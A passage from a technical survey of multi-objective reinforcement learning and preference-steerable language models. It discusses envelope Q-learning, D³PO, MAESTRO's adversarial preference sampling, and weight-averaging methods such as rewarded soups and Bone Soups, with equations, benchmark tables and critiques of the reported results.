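The second rule, the envelope rule, considers what the agent would do under other preferences but scores every candidate by the current one. Suppose the best continuation found so far for equal weights returns (4, 4), while one already found for weights of (0.7, 0.3) returns (7, 6). Under equal weights, these score 4 and 6.5. The simple rule builds its target from (4, 4) until the agent finds the better continuation again under equal weights, whereas the envelope rule uses (7, 6) immediately. This only works because the network stores vectors. If it stored only 6.7, the value of (7, 6) under weights of (0.7, 0.3), the agent could not calculate the continuation's value under other weights.

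The agent stores only transitions (state, action, reward vector, next state) and samples a new batch of preference vectors at each update. It computes a target for every pairing of a stored transition with a sampled preference, so one step in the environment trains the network for many trade-offs.

Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates of this kind converge to the best achievable weighted return for every preference. Policies that tie at a given preference have the same weighted return but may have different return vectors. The proof covers exact updates, which a neural network only approximates. Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also tends to select overestimates, and the envelope rule has more candidates to choose from. Yang and colleagues use double Q-learning, a standard way to reduce that bias.

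The jumps described in the previous section are also a problem here, because abrupt changes are hard for a network to fit. The training loss therefore starts as the squared error of the whole vector and shifts gradually to the error of the weighted sum, which varies continuously with the weight.

In one test the agent walks down a binary tree to one of 64 leaves, each holding a different mix of six nutrients. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 on a measure of how many of the best leaves it found, where 1 is perfect, and the simple rule scored 0.914. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.* with five objectives, envelope Q-learning had an average weighted score of 321 ± 147 over five runs, and the simple rule had 163 ± 78. The two methods scored almost the same on a small treasure-hunting grid, and both did worse on a tree with 128 leaves. Yang and colleagues built the tree so that every leaf is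 best for some weight and gave the treasure problem a convex front, so neither test contained an unsupported policy like D.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the agent could infer the preference behind a new task. Given only a scalar reward, the agent kept its network fixed and searched for the preference vector that earned the most. On trees that rewarded one nutrient, it put most of the weight on that nutrient after 15 attempts. The Mario results were weaker than Yang and colleagues suggest, because in two of the five variants the largest inferred weight fell on the wrong objective.

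### Interference and collapse in robot control

Envelope Q-learning has to compare every action, which is impractical for a robot that sets continuous torques at each joint. Developers often use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for such robots. PPO estimates an action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and raises the probability of actions with positive advantages. To keep each update small, PPO uses clipping, which stops rewarding further changes to an action's probability once the ratio $\rho$ of its new probability to its old one leaves the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$.

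Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, identify two failures in agents of this type. The first is interference, which arises because most methods multiply each objective's advantage by its weight and add the results before clipping, so an action that helps speed but hurts energy efficiency produces a sum near zero. In their tests, this addition removed 50 to 65 per cent of the total size of the advantages, and the gradients of two objectives pointed in opposing directions in 30 to 55 per cent of training steps. The second is collapse, in which the network settles on one or two safe behaviours whatever the preference.

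Their method, D³PO, clips each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards:

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)\right], \qquad \text{maximise } \sum_i w_i L_i$$

Inside the clipping range, as Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge, the gradient is the same whether the objectives are clipped before or after they are weighted and added. The order matters once the probability ratio leaves that range. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and equal weights, an action might have advantages of +3 for speed and −2 for energy, and its probability might already have risen by 30 per cent. Adding first gives an advantage of +0.5, so clipping applies and the gradient is zero. Clipping first removes only the speed term's gradient, and the energy term's gradient then lowers the probability.

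This makes the cancellation figures less damning than they look. If an action gains exactly as much speed as it costs in energy, an equally weighted sum is indifferent to it, and a gradient of zero is correct. What late weighting seems to do is hold the policy closer to its previous version wherever the objectives disagree. That may well stabilise training, but it isn't the same as recovering lost information. (Ambadkar and colleagues also rescale each objective's signals, so that an objective with large rewards doesn't swamp the rest.)

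Against collapse, D³PO adds a penalty that compares the policy's behaviour under a preference $\mathbf{w}$ and a slightly perturbed one $\mathbf{w}'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s,\mathbf{w})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s,\mathbf{w}')\bigr) - \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\rVert_1\Bigr)^2\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the divergence between the two behaviours equals $\alpha$ times the distance between the preferences. It pushes behaviour to change gradually with the preference, even where the same policy is best across a wide range of weights. Some of this variety could reduce return, much as smoothing did in the previous section.

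The measured gains are still large. Each method used 5 million environment steps. The rows use different powers of ten, so hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Objectives | Best rival's hypervolume | D³PO's hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 1.20 ± 0.09 | 1.35 ± 0.08 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.70 ± 0.29 | 2.20 ± 0.05 |
| Ant | 2 | 1.17 ± 0.25 | 2.88 ± 0.03 |
| Ant | 3 | 1.08 ± 0.16 | 3.65 ± 0.35 |
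| Humanoid | 2 | 2.08 ± 0.09 | 4.03 ± 0.05 |
| Building control | 9 | 6.38 ± 0.08 | 7.77 ± 0.11 |

Hypervolume multiplies the objectives together, so it exaggerates gains when there are many objectives. On the three-objective Ant, a hypervolume ratio of 3.4 corresponds to about 50 per cent more on each objective if the front keeps its shape. On the building task, 22 per cent more hypervolume corresponds to about 2 per cent more on each objective.

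The number of training steps also affects the comparison. Two of the competing methods train many separate policies, and Ambadkar and colleagues say that the original papers on both left parallel simulators out of their step counts, which understated the experience used by a factor of six to eight. When all methods get the same total number of steps, one shared network has an obvious advantage over many networks that each need their own data. The separate networks might close some of the gap with more steps.

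Shorter runs of 1.5 million steps separate the effects of the two changes. On the Humanoid, the full method reached 3.76, compared with 1.50 without late weighting and 2.32 without the diversity penalty. In both of the reduced versions, the policy collapsed to a single point. On the Ant, removing the penalty made no clear difference (1.86 against 1.91). Varying the penalty's strength between 0.01 and 1 made little difference, but changing its target had a larger effect. With $\alpha$ set to zero, the penalty rewards identical behavior under different preferences, and the Humanoid policy collapsed again.

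Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, deal with conflicting gradients more directly. They train one preference-conditioned policy with multi-objective optimisation algorithms, which adjust the combined update to keep the outcome in the region of the front the user asked for. They report better control than earlier methods on tasks with up to six objectives. A drawback is that, according to Ambadkar and colleagues, each update requires solving a small constrained optimisation problem. In the comparison above, this method was the best rival on the three-objective Hopper and the two-objective Ant.

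### Preferences the agent has not trained on

One explanation for collapse is that a single set of parameters has to serve everyone. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, loosen that restriction with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. Theirs takes the preference vector and produces parameters $\phi(\mathbf{w})$ for the policy. Because hypernetwork outputs can fluctuate badly during training, they blend them with a shared set of parameters $\theta_1$:

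$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\phi(\mathbf{w})$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every user gets the same policy. Larger values allow more difference between users but can make training less stable. The training objective is still the expected weighted return. Liu and colleagues report better hypervolume and more even coverage than earlier methods, and say that the hypernetwork can produce a policy for any preference without fine-tuning. However, they draw training preferences uniformly from the whole range, so a new preference vector is always close to some that the network has trained on.

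A harder test withholds some preferences from training. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes FP2, a policy that learns from recorded trajectories instead of acting in an environment, which makes preferences easy to withhold. FP2 gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of states and actions, guided by the preference weights and a short text description of them. Its developers removed 30 per cent of the data, in one version to test interpolation and in another to test extrapolation. They trained FP2 first on all the remaining data and then on the best trajectories in that data.

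In the held-out regions of the interpolation test, FP2 had a hypervolume of 5.70 on the Ant without further training. A copy trained from scratch for 1,000 steps on samples from those regions reached 5.04. The same training raised FP2's hypervolume to 5.83 on the Ant but lowered it slightly on the Hopper, from 1.95 to 1.89.

Because hypervolume doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they asked for, FP2's developers also compare the direction of each result with that of a reference point on the front, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0.5 means a right angle. Without further training, FP2 scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on four of the six robots and 0.85 on the Ant, but only 0.54 on the Hopper. The Hopper policy had more than twice the hypervolume of the copy trained from scratch, so it could produce good trade-offs in the gap, but often not the one requested.

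FP2's median gain over the strongest earlier method was about 1 per cent in hypervolume and 29 per cent in evenness of coverage. That is roughly what one would expect from a method that can't collect better trajectories than those in its dataset. The numerical weights steer FP2 more than the text does. On the three-objective Hopper, removing the weights cut the hypervolume from 3.70 to 3.21, while removing the text cut it to 3.53. The text came from fixed templates, so the test is little evidence of how FP2 would handle a user's own words.

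### Where the preference enters a language model

A language model already takes text as input, so the obvious place to put the preference is the prompt. Lee and colleagues, whose method competes with the three below, describe the earlier choices as follows.

| Method | What carries the preference | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Target reward values in the prompt | The model learns to reproduce answers labelled with the scores they earned |
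| MO-ODPO | Weights in the prompt | The weights decide which of two sampled answers counts as better |
| Panacea | Weights as singular values of the adapters | Training maximises the expected weighted return under a fixed distribution |

In Rewards-in-Context, the developer scores existing answers with each reward model, writes the scores into the prompts, and fine-tunes the model to produce the matching answers. A user can then request target scores, such as high helpfulness and moderate harmlessness. In principle, the user can target an unsupported point like D, which no weight can select. The user can also request a combination that no answer achieves, such as full marks on two conflicting objectives, and then the training examples give little guidance. To set sensible targets, the developer needs the range of each reward and a rule for converting a user's weights into targets.

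MO-ODPO puts the preference weights in the prompt. The model writes two answers, the developer computes each one's weighted reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.3 and 0.8. The first wins only if helpfulness has a weight above 0.5, so training on this pair under different weights helps the model learn to respond to them. If one answer is better on both counts, it wins under every preference, and training on the pair doesn't help with steering. The method therefore depends on a starting model that already produces answers with different strengths.

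This may explain why the curve stayed bunched together when Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO with low-rank adapters on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. Training for more epochs moved the curve outwards but did not spread it. The original work trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer and reported a spread curve, so Lee and colleagues attribute the bunching to their own set-up rather than to MO-ODPO.

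Panacea applies the user's weights inside the model's adapters instead of in the prompt. An adapter's correction $BA$ is a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. Panacea trains patterns for each objective and sets their strengths to the user's weights in every adapted layer, so doubling an objective's weight doubles the strength of its pattern throughout the network. A weight in the prompt has no such guaranteed effect, because the rest of the text also influences the model. Lee and colleagues suspect that longer prompts weaken the weight's effect unless training keeps rewarding the model for following it. However, anyone who can edit the prompt can use a prompt-based setting without changing how the model runs.

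### Letting an adversary choose the preferences

MO-ODPO and Panacea both fix the distribution of training preferences in advance. MO-ODPO uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that sum to one. Its parameters set where the draws concentrate. For two objectives, parameters of (1, 1) make every split equally likely, and 20 per cent of draws give one objective a weight below 0.1. That share rises to 41 per cent with (0.5, 0.5) and falls to 0.2 per cent with (5, 5), because draws then cluster around an even split. In tuning, MO-ODPO got its best results with a parameter value of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another.

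Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It sets up a contest between the policy and an adversary that controls the Dirichlet parameters $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})\bigr)\right]$$

The model receives the preference as a percentage prefix, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". A short instruction after the prefix describes each objective and tells the model to favour those with higher weights. The parameters $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ start at one, so every preference is equally likely at first. Each round of training has three stages.

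1. **The adversary moves.** The developer draws eight prompts and a preference for each, and the model answers them. Each reward becomes a soft rank between 0 and 1 that says how the answer compares with the other seven on that objective. This keeps an objective with large raw scores from dominating. The weighted sum of an answer's ranks is its payoff $R_j$, and the parameters change according to

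$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}(R_j - b)\Bigl(\ln w_j^{(i)} - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi\bigl(\textstyle\sum_k \alpha_k\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta \hat g_i}$$

where $b$ is the average payoff, $\eta$ is a step size (0.1 for two objectives) and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which centres the logarithm around its expected value.

2. **The model practises.** The developer draws 64 prompts with preferences from the updated distribution, and the model answers those too.

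3. **The policy moves.** The developer estimates a separate advantage for each objective, adds them up using the weights in the prompt, and applies an ordinary PPO update.

Suppose $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ starts at (1, 1) and the adversary draws a preference that gives the first objective a weight of 0.1 and has a payoff 0.2 below average. Before averaging over the batch, this draw adds $(-0.2)(-1.30) = 0.26$ to $\hat g_1$ and $-0.18$ to $\hat g_2$. The adversary then lowers the first parameter and raises the second, so later draws more often give the first objective a low weight, and poorly served preferences become more common. Limits on $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ stop the distribution from narrowing to a single preference, which would make training change abruptly whenever the worst preference changed.

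The third stage adds the advantages before clipping, the order that Ambadkar and colleagues criticise, but MAESTRO still produced a wide range of behaviour. Lee and colleagues don't test late weighting, so these results don't show whether it would help a language model.

For example, when asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model at full helpfulness lists deer, ducks and larger game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licences. At full harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

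Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two sets of assistant prompts and on Reddit summaries. The hypervolumes below, averaged over five runs, compare the methods that train one steerable model. The assistant columns use BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions.

| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary quality–faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |
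| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.48 ± 0.11 |

MAESTRO also took the least compute to train, and it stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the harmless–helpful answers with reward models that training hadn't used. But they had to reimplement Panacea, and they ran every method on the same small model. On summaries, a method that merges specialist models practically tied with MAESTRO at 1.47.

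The summarisation task involves little trade-off between the objectives. On the assistant prompts, the two reward models rank two answers the same way only 26 to 38 per cent of the time, so improving one objective usually worsens the other. On summaries, they do so 44 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When Lee and colleagues used a different quality model, MAESTRO gave nearly the same answers at every preference setting, and even separate training runs for each preference produced only slightly different results. If changing the preference has little effect, the objectives may therefore barely conflict, and training may not have failed.

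### Does the adversary earn its place?

Lee and colleagues isolated the adversary's contribution by training the same model with three fixed distributions, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5), on a second set of assistant prompts. Of the three, the centre-heavy (5, 5) worked best on harmless–helpful and worst on humour–helpful, where its curve collapsed. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. Its lead was modest on harmless–helpful, where it covered the same span as (5, 5) with better trade-offs, and much larger on humour–helpful.

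This is good evidence against copying a sampling distribution from one pair of objectives to another. The evidence for the adversary itself is less complete, because all three fixed distributions treat the two objectives symmetrically, while the adversary can favour one of them. A fixed distribution that favoured one objective might have achieved some of the same gain.

It is also unclear why the adversary helps. It selects preferences with a low weighted return, which aren't necessarily those where the policy falls far short of the best possible return. In the four-policy example, an agent that plays perfectly at every weight earns 10 at either end of the range but only 6.36 at a weight of 0.364. An adversary would keep sampling near 0.364 even though the agent can't improve there. Lee and colleagues find that the weighted return on BeaverTails is far lower near the centre than at the ends,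 and conclude that the adversary concentrates on the interior. But concentrating on the centre from the start ruined the results on humour–helpful.

Timing might explain this. If a policy ignores the preference, its answers have the same expected ranks whatever the prefix, so every preference has the same expected payoff and the adversary receives only noise. The adversary would then stay near its even starting distribution and drift towards the centre only once the policy began to respond to the prefix. If so, a fixed schedule that starts even and later narrows might work about as well, but Lee and colleagues don't test one. They describe the adversary's update as a heuristic because the soft ranks keep it from following the exact gradient of the stated objective.

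The model covered less of the extremes without the instruction that describes the objectives. Replacing the soft ranks with rewards rescaled to a known range made little difference. A model trained on one pair of objectives could also respond to a prefix for the other pair, and its range was four to five times that of the untrained model given the same prompts. Both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective was new each time.

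### What MAESTRO's optimality result assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that a policy solves the contest to within $\varepsilon$ if, for every preference, its weighted return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best the network could achieve for that preference alone. When all the weights are positive, such a policy is also approximately Pareto-optimal among the policies the network can represent.

Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption that one set of parameters can serve every preference nearly as well as separate sets could, which critics of single-network methods doubt. The result doesn't guarantee that training will find those parameters. Its converse is also false, since a policy can do as well as possible on its worst preference and still be far from Pareto-optimal at others. The result covers only supported points because the method relies on weighted sums.

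It also gives no reason to prefer an adversary. Lee and colleagues point out that if one set of parameters is exactly optimal for every preference, it also maximises the average under any fixed distribution of preferences. The adversary could matter only when the network can't be optimal for every preference at once or hasn't finished learning, and the evidence for those cases is experimental.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model makes some compromise likely. A specialist is trained on one objective's reward at full weight, while a shared policy that mostly ignores the prefix is in effect trained on each of two rewards at half weight on average, under the same penalty. Dividing the penalty coefficient by the number of objectives would restore the balance for such a policy. Lee and colleagues tried this and got better curves, which suggests that their model had only partly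 learned to follow the prefix. They had also allowed the model to move further from the reference in those runs, which may explain some of the improvement.

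## Interpolating the weights of specialist models

A policy that serves every preference has to compromise during training. Rewarded soups, the parameter-averaging method that Rame and colleagues introduced in 2023, delays the compromise until after training. Its specialists all start as copies of one pre-trained model, and the user mixes their parameters, also called weights, as $\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i$, where the coefficients $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. The result is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no more compute than running one specialist. The user can set the coefficients equal to the preference vector, or try several mixtures on sample inputs and keep the one that scores best. In an image-captioning test, both approaches came close to the best mixture available.

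It is surprising that interpolating weights works at all, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Averaging the weights of two good networks could easily produce a bad one.

### Two working hypotheses

Rame and colleagues state openly that their method rests on two assumptions, which they test but can't prove in general. One is linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_k$ and every choice of coefficients, the averaged model should score at least the average of the specialists' scores:

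$$R_k\Bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i\Bigr) \geq \sum_i \lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is what an operator would get by sending each request to specialist $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$. Connectivity therefore means only that averaging the weights does no worse than this random routing.

The other, much stronger assumption is the Pareto hypothesis, that the averaged models trace the whole Pareto front. A trade-off curve can lie well above the coin-toss line and still fall short of the front, so evidence for connectivity is not evidence for Pareto optimality.

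### Why specialists need a common starting point

A tiny network shows what can go wrong without one. It has two neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, ax) + \max(0, bx)$$

The output is $|x|$ for both $(a, b) = (1, -1)$ and $(a, b) = (-1, 1)$, because the two settings differ only in which neuron handles positive inputs and which handles negative ones. Averaging the two sets of parameters gives $(0, 0)$, which makes the output zero for every input. Networks trained from different random starts can differ in this way throughout, and Rame and colleagues note that connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch. Attempts to align matching neurons before averaging had only moderate success.

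Copies of a pre-trained model start with each neuron in the same role, and fine-tuning usually moves their parameters only a short distance. When two models' parameters are close, the averaged network's outputs are approximately the average of the two models' outputs, with an error that grows as the square of the distance between the parameters. Long training might therefore cause problems by moving the models further apart. Rame and colleagues still got good trade-off curves after doubling the number of training epochs for news summaries and image captions, which suggests that fine-tuning runs of about that length are not too long.

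### Averages against separate training runs

Their main language test used LLaMA-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. They trained one low-rank adapter to write complete summaries and another to write factually accurate ones. They compared averages of the two adapters with models trained separately on different weightings of the rewards. Their hypervolume measures the area between the curve and an ideal point, so lower is better, which is the reverse of the usual convention.

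| Texts to summarise | Averages of two specialists | One training run per weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

On news, averaging left about 8 per cent more area uncovered. The difference on Reddit is 1 per cent, effectively a tie without a measure of how much repeated runs vary. Matching the separate runs supports the Pareto hypothesis only to the extent that those runs reach the front.

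The interpolated models still write readable text. For a story about vigilante killings in Malawi, the completeness specialist mentions the United Nations, the US embassy and no-go zones, and runs to the length limit. The accuracy specialist writes only that the violence has caused widespread panic and death. The mixtures in between lose detail gradually, but their content can change abruptly even when the scores change smoothly. With a coefficient of 0.7 on the accuracy specialist, the text says that the mobs made arrests, and with 0.9, it says that the authorities did.

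Across their other tasks, averaging did best when the rewards were similar. With two reward models that scored the beauty of images, the averages beat the separate runs. An average with 10 or 20 per cent of the second specialist even beat the first specialist on its own reward. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging also smooths out noise from training, as it does for models trained on the same objective. Performance worsened when they added a reward inversely related to image quality. In captioning, separate runs did better when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a text-similarity score that conflicted with the others. On a simulated humanoid with a fast specialist and a cautious one, a single run on an even mixture of the rewards slightly beat the averages.

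This pattern is a problem for steering, since users most need control over the trade-off when the objectives conflict. But averaging isn't always the cause of a poor result. Rame and colleagues also trained specialists to find small, medium and large objects in pictures. The uniform average of the three did about as well as the initial model, and so did a single model trained on the combined rewards.

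### A two-parameter case in which averaging falls short

With only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, one can compute the true front and see how connectivity can hold while the Pareto hypothesis fails. Suppose the objectives are to minimise two losses:

$$L_1 = x^2 + 4y^2, \qquad L_2 = 4(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$$

The specialist for $L_1$ sits at $(0, 0)$ and the specialist for $L_2$ at $(1, 1)$.

| Choice | Parameters $(x, y)$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
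|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Specialist 2 | (1, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Fair coin between them | either | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of their parameters | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Best for equal weights | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Averaging halves the coin's expected losses, so it easily passes the connectivity test. Yet the point (0.8, 0.2) beats the average on both objectives. More generally, with a share $t$ of specialist 2, the average has losses $5t^2$ and $5(1-t)^2$, which never exceed the coin's $5t$ and $5(1-t)$. But every average except the two specialists themselves is dominated by some other point.

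This is because $L_1$ is more sensitive to $y$ and $L_2$ is more sensitive to $x$. A good compromise keeps $y$ near specialist 1's value and $x$ near specialist 2's. That requires specialist 1's share to be 0.8 for $y$ and 0.2 for $x$, but averaging applies the same share to both parameters.

Rame and colleagues identify this cause in their own proof. They assume that the rewards are quadratic and that their directions of curvature line up, as they do in the example. Smooth functions look roughly quadratic over short distances, so the assumption is reasonable when the specialists stay close together. Even then, the proof guarantees only that the best average is nearly optimal. For a weight $w$ on the second objective, and specialists that each lose $\Delta$ on the other's reward, the shortfall in weighted reward is at most

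$$\frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2 + M}\,\Delta$$

where $M$ is the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. In the example, $M = 4$, $\Delta = 5$ and $w = 0.5$, so the bound is 0.45. The actual shortfall, 1.25 minus 0.80, is also 0.45, so the example is as bad as the proof allows at that ratio. With the same $\Delta$ and $w$, the bound would be 0.14 for a ratio of 2 and 0.84 for a ratio of 10.

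The ratio is 1 when both rewards have the same curvature in every direction, and the bound is then zero. Averages are also optimal when one reward's curvature is a constant multiple of the other's, but the coefficients need adjusting. If reward 1 is four times as sharply curved as reward 2 in every direction, a user who weights the rewards equally should give specialist 1 a coefficient of 0.8, not 0.5.

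One remedy is to give each parameter its own coefficient, based on how sensitive each reward is to that parameter. Rame and colleagues say the obstacle is estimating those sensitivities for a network with billions of parameters.

Tests against a known front, such as the Deep Sea Treasure comparison, agree with the example. Later work on combining token probabilities also includes a proof that parameter averages can miss the optimum. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that existing alignment methods consistently miss the known front on synthetic data, and it lists rewarded soups among the methods with limited expressivity. But its illustrated comparison is with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, so it is weak evidence about how far parameter averages fall short of the front.

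### Averaging models trained on mixed rewards

If the line between two specialists misses the best compromises, one can choose different endpoints. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, train what they call backbone models on mixtures of the rewards and average those instead. With two objectives and a mixing level $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, the backbones maximise

$$h_1 = \beta R_1 + (1-\beta) R_2, \qquad h_2 = (1-\beta) R_1 + \beta R_2$$

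A backbone therefore already embodies a compromise, and its coefficient can't simply equal the user's weight. For a user who puts weight $w_1$ on the first objective, the coefficients have to reproduce that weight from the two mixtures:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{w_1 - (1-\beta)}{2\beta - 1}, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1 - \lambda_1$$

With $\beta = 0.7$, a user who wants reward weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets the first backbone unchanged, and equal weights give the average of the two backbones. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 require coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, which move the model past the first backbone and away from the second. For more objectives, each backbone gives $\beta$ to one reward and splits the rest equally among the others. Inverting the matrix of these mixtures gives the coefficients.

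Applied to the two-parameter example with $\beta = 0.7$, the method produces the following weighted losses. (The other half of the range is a mirror image.)

| Weight on $L_2$ | Average of specialists | Bone Soups | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.229 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.436 | 0.374 |
| 0.3 | 1.050 | 0.713 | 0.713 |
| 0.5 | 1.250 | 0.805 | 0.800 |

Bone Soups removes nearly all of the shortfall in the middle of the range. It does worse at the end, because it has to extrapolate to a specialist that the developer never trained. A developer could keep the pure specialists for users who care about only one objective, but this requires extra training runs. Bone Soups is also less modular than rewarded soups, where a new objective needs only a new specialist. Bone Soups trains every backbone on every reward, so a new objective changes all of them.

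Xie and colleagues warn that a small $\beta$ produces backbones that barely differ, which makes the merged model harder to control. By the formula above, at $\beta = 0.6$ a user who cares only about the first objective needs coefficients of 3 and −2, which double or triple any error in a backbone. Xie and colleagues choose $\beta$ by briefly training backbones at several candidate values and comparing the results.

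Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging on Llama 2 7B, with $\beta = 0.7$ and five runs per method. Higher hypervolume is better, and figures can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary quality–faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.47 ± 0.03 |

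Bone Soups was ahead on all three tasks. It was also ahead at the preference each method served worst, where its weighted return on harmless–helpful was 0.41, compared with 0.29 for rewarded soups. MAESTRO did better than both on the assistant tasks. Plain averaging still beat Rewards-in-Context and Panacea on both assistant tasks, so a shared model conditioned on the preference isn't automatically better than averaging two specialists.

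The summarisation column is hard to reconcile with the 2023 tie on Reddit. Both teams trained on Reddit posts and appear to have used the same two reward models. Bone Soups starts from two runs on mixed rewards, so it should have gained little if averaged specialists were as good as such runs, but its hypervolume was 59 per cent higher than theirs. The teams used different base models, length limits and penalties for moving away from the reference model, and any of these differences could matter. At the least, the 2023 tie shouldn't be taken as a general property of averaging on that task.

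Lee and colleagues also found that the trade-off curve of Bone Soups collapses at some values of $\beta$, most clearly at 0.6, which they say the original work suggests as best. The large coefficients at 0.6 may partly explain the collapse there. They were testing a competing method, and they left out its extrapolation step because the released code tunes that step on data overlapping the training set. Their figures may therefore understate what the full method can do, though not its sensitivity to $\beta$.

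### Short steps between control policies

Robot policies often start from random parameters, so a developer may have no common pre-trained model from which to train the specialists. In *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2025) look for a useful direction near one trained policy and follow it a short way, rather than interpolating between distant policies.

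In a preliminary test on a simulated swimmer, the researchers trained two policies separately under different weightings of the objectives, then briefly retrained the first under the second's weighting. Its returns moved most of the way towards those of the second policy, but its parameters stayed close to their original values. The two separately trained policies were far apart in parameters, even after the researchers paired up the neurons that matched best. Policies with similar returns can therefore have very different parameters, but a small change in parameters can produce a large and orderly change in returns.

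The full method, LLE-MORL, has five stages:

1. Train six base policies with PPO under evenly spaced preference weights.
2. Retrain each base policy $\theta$ briefly under slightly different weights to get $\theta'$, and record the direction $\Delta\theta = \theta' - \theta$. With three objectives, each base policy needs two such directions.
3. Create candidates $\theta + \alpha\,\Delta\theta$ for values of $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.05, with no training.
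4. Run the candidates, measure their returns and discard the dominated ones.
5. Fine-tune each survivor briefly under the weights that match its position.

A step size $\alpha$ of 0 gives the base policy, 1 gives the retrained policy, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond it. For two objectives, the base policies' objective weights are 0.2 apart and retraining shifts them by 0.1. With extrapolation, each base policy covers 0.15 on either side, so neighbouring ranges overlap. Steering across the whole range requires switching between base policies as well as changing $\alpha$.

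The fifth stage trains each surviving policy separately, so only the version without that stage counts as steering. The table below gives hypervolumes for both versions. The budget was 1 million environment steps for two-objective tasks and 2 million for three-objective tasks. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Objectives | Strongest rival | Without final fine-tuning | With final fine-tuning |
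|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 7.05 ± 0.39 | 7.74 ± 0.22 | 7.82 ± 0.24 |
| Hopper | 2 | 3.75 ± 0.25 | 4.76 ± 0.08 | 4.87 ± 0.09 |
| Ant | 2 | 1.84 ± 0.31 | 2.58 ± 0.22 | 2.68 ± 0.22 |
| Hopper | 3 | 9.01 ± 0.10 | 10.20 ± 0.36 | 10.63 ± 0.40 |
| Ant | 3 | 2.69 ± 0.01 | 3.38 ± 0.38 | 3.61 ± 0.31 |

Most of the gain comes from the training-free steps. But Xia and colleagues also measured expected utility, the weighted return of the best available policy averaged over preferences. One rival method slightly outscored even the fine-tuned version on this measure in both three-objective tasks (3.82 against 3.69 on the Hopper and 1.98 against 1.96 on the Ant). These gaps are within the reported spread, but they don't support the claim of an advantage on both measures. The step budget also seems to cover only training, though each candidate has to run in the simulator too. The grid contains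 366 candidates for two objectives and more than 22,000 for three.

### Where the local map stops holding

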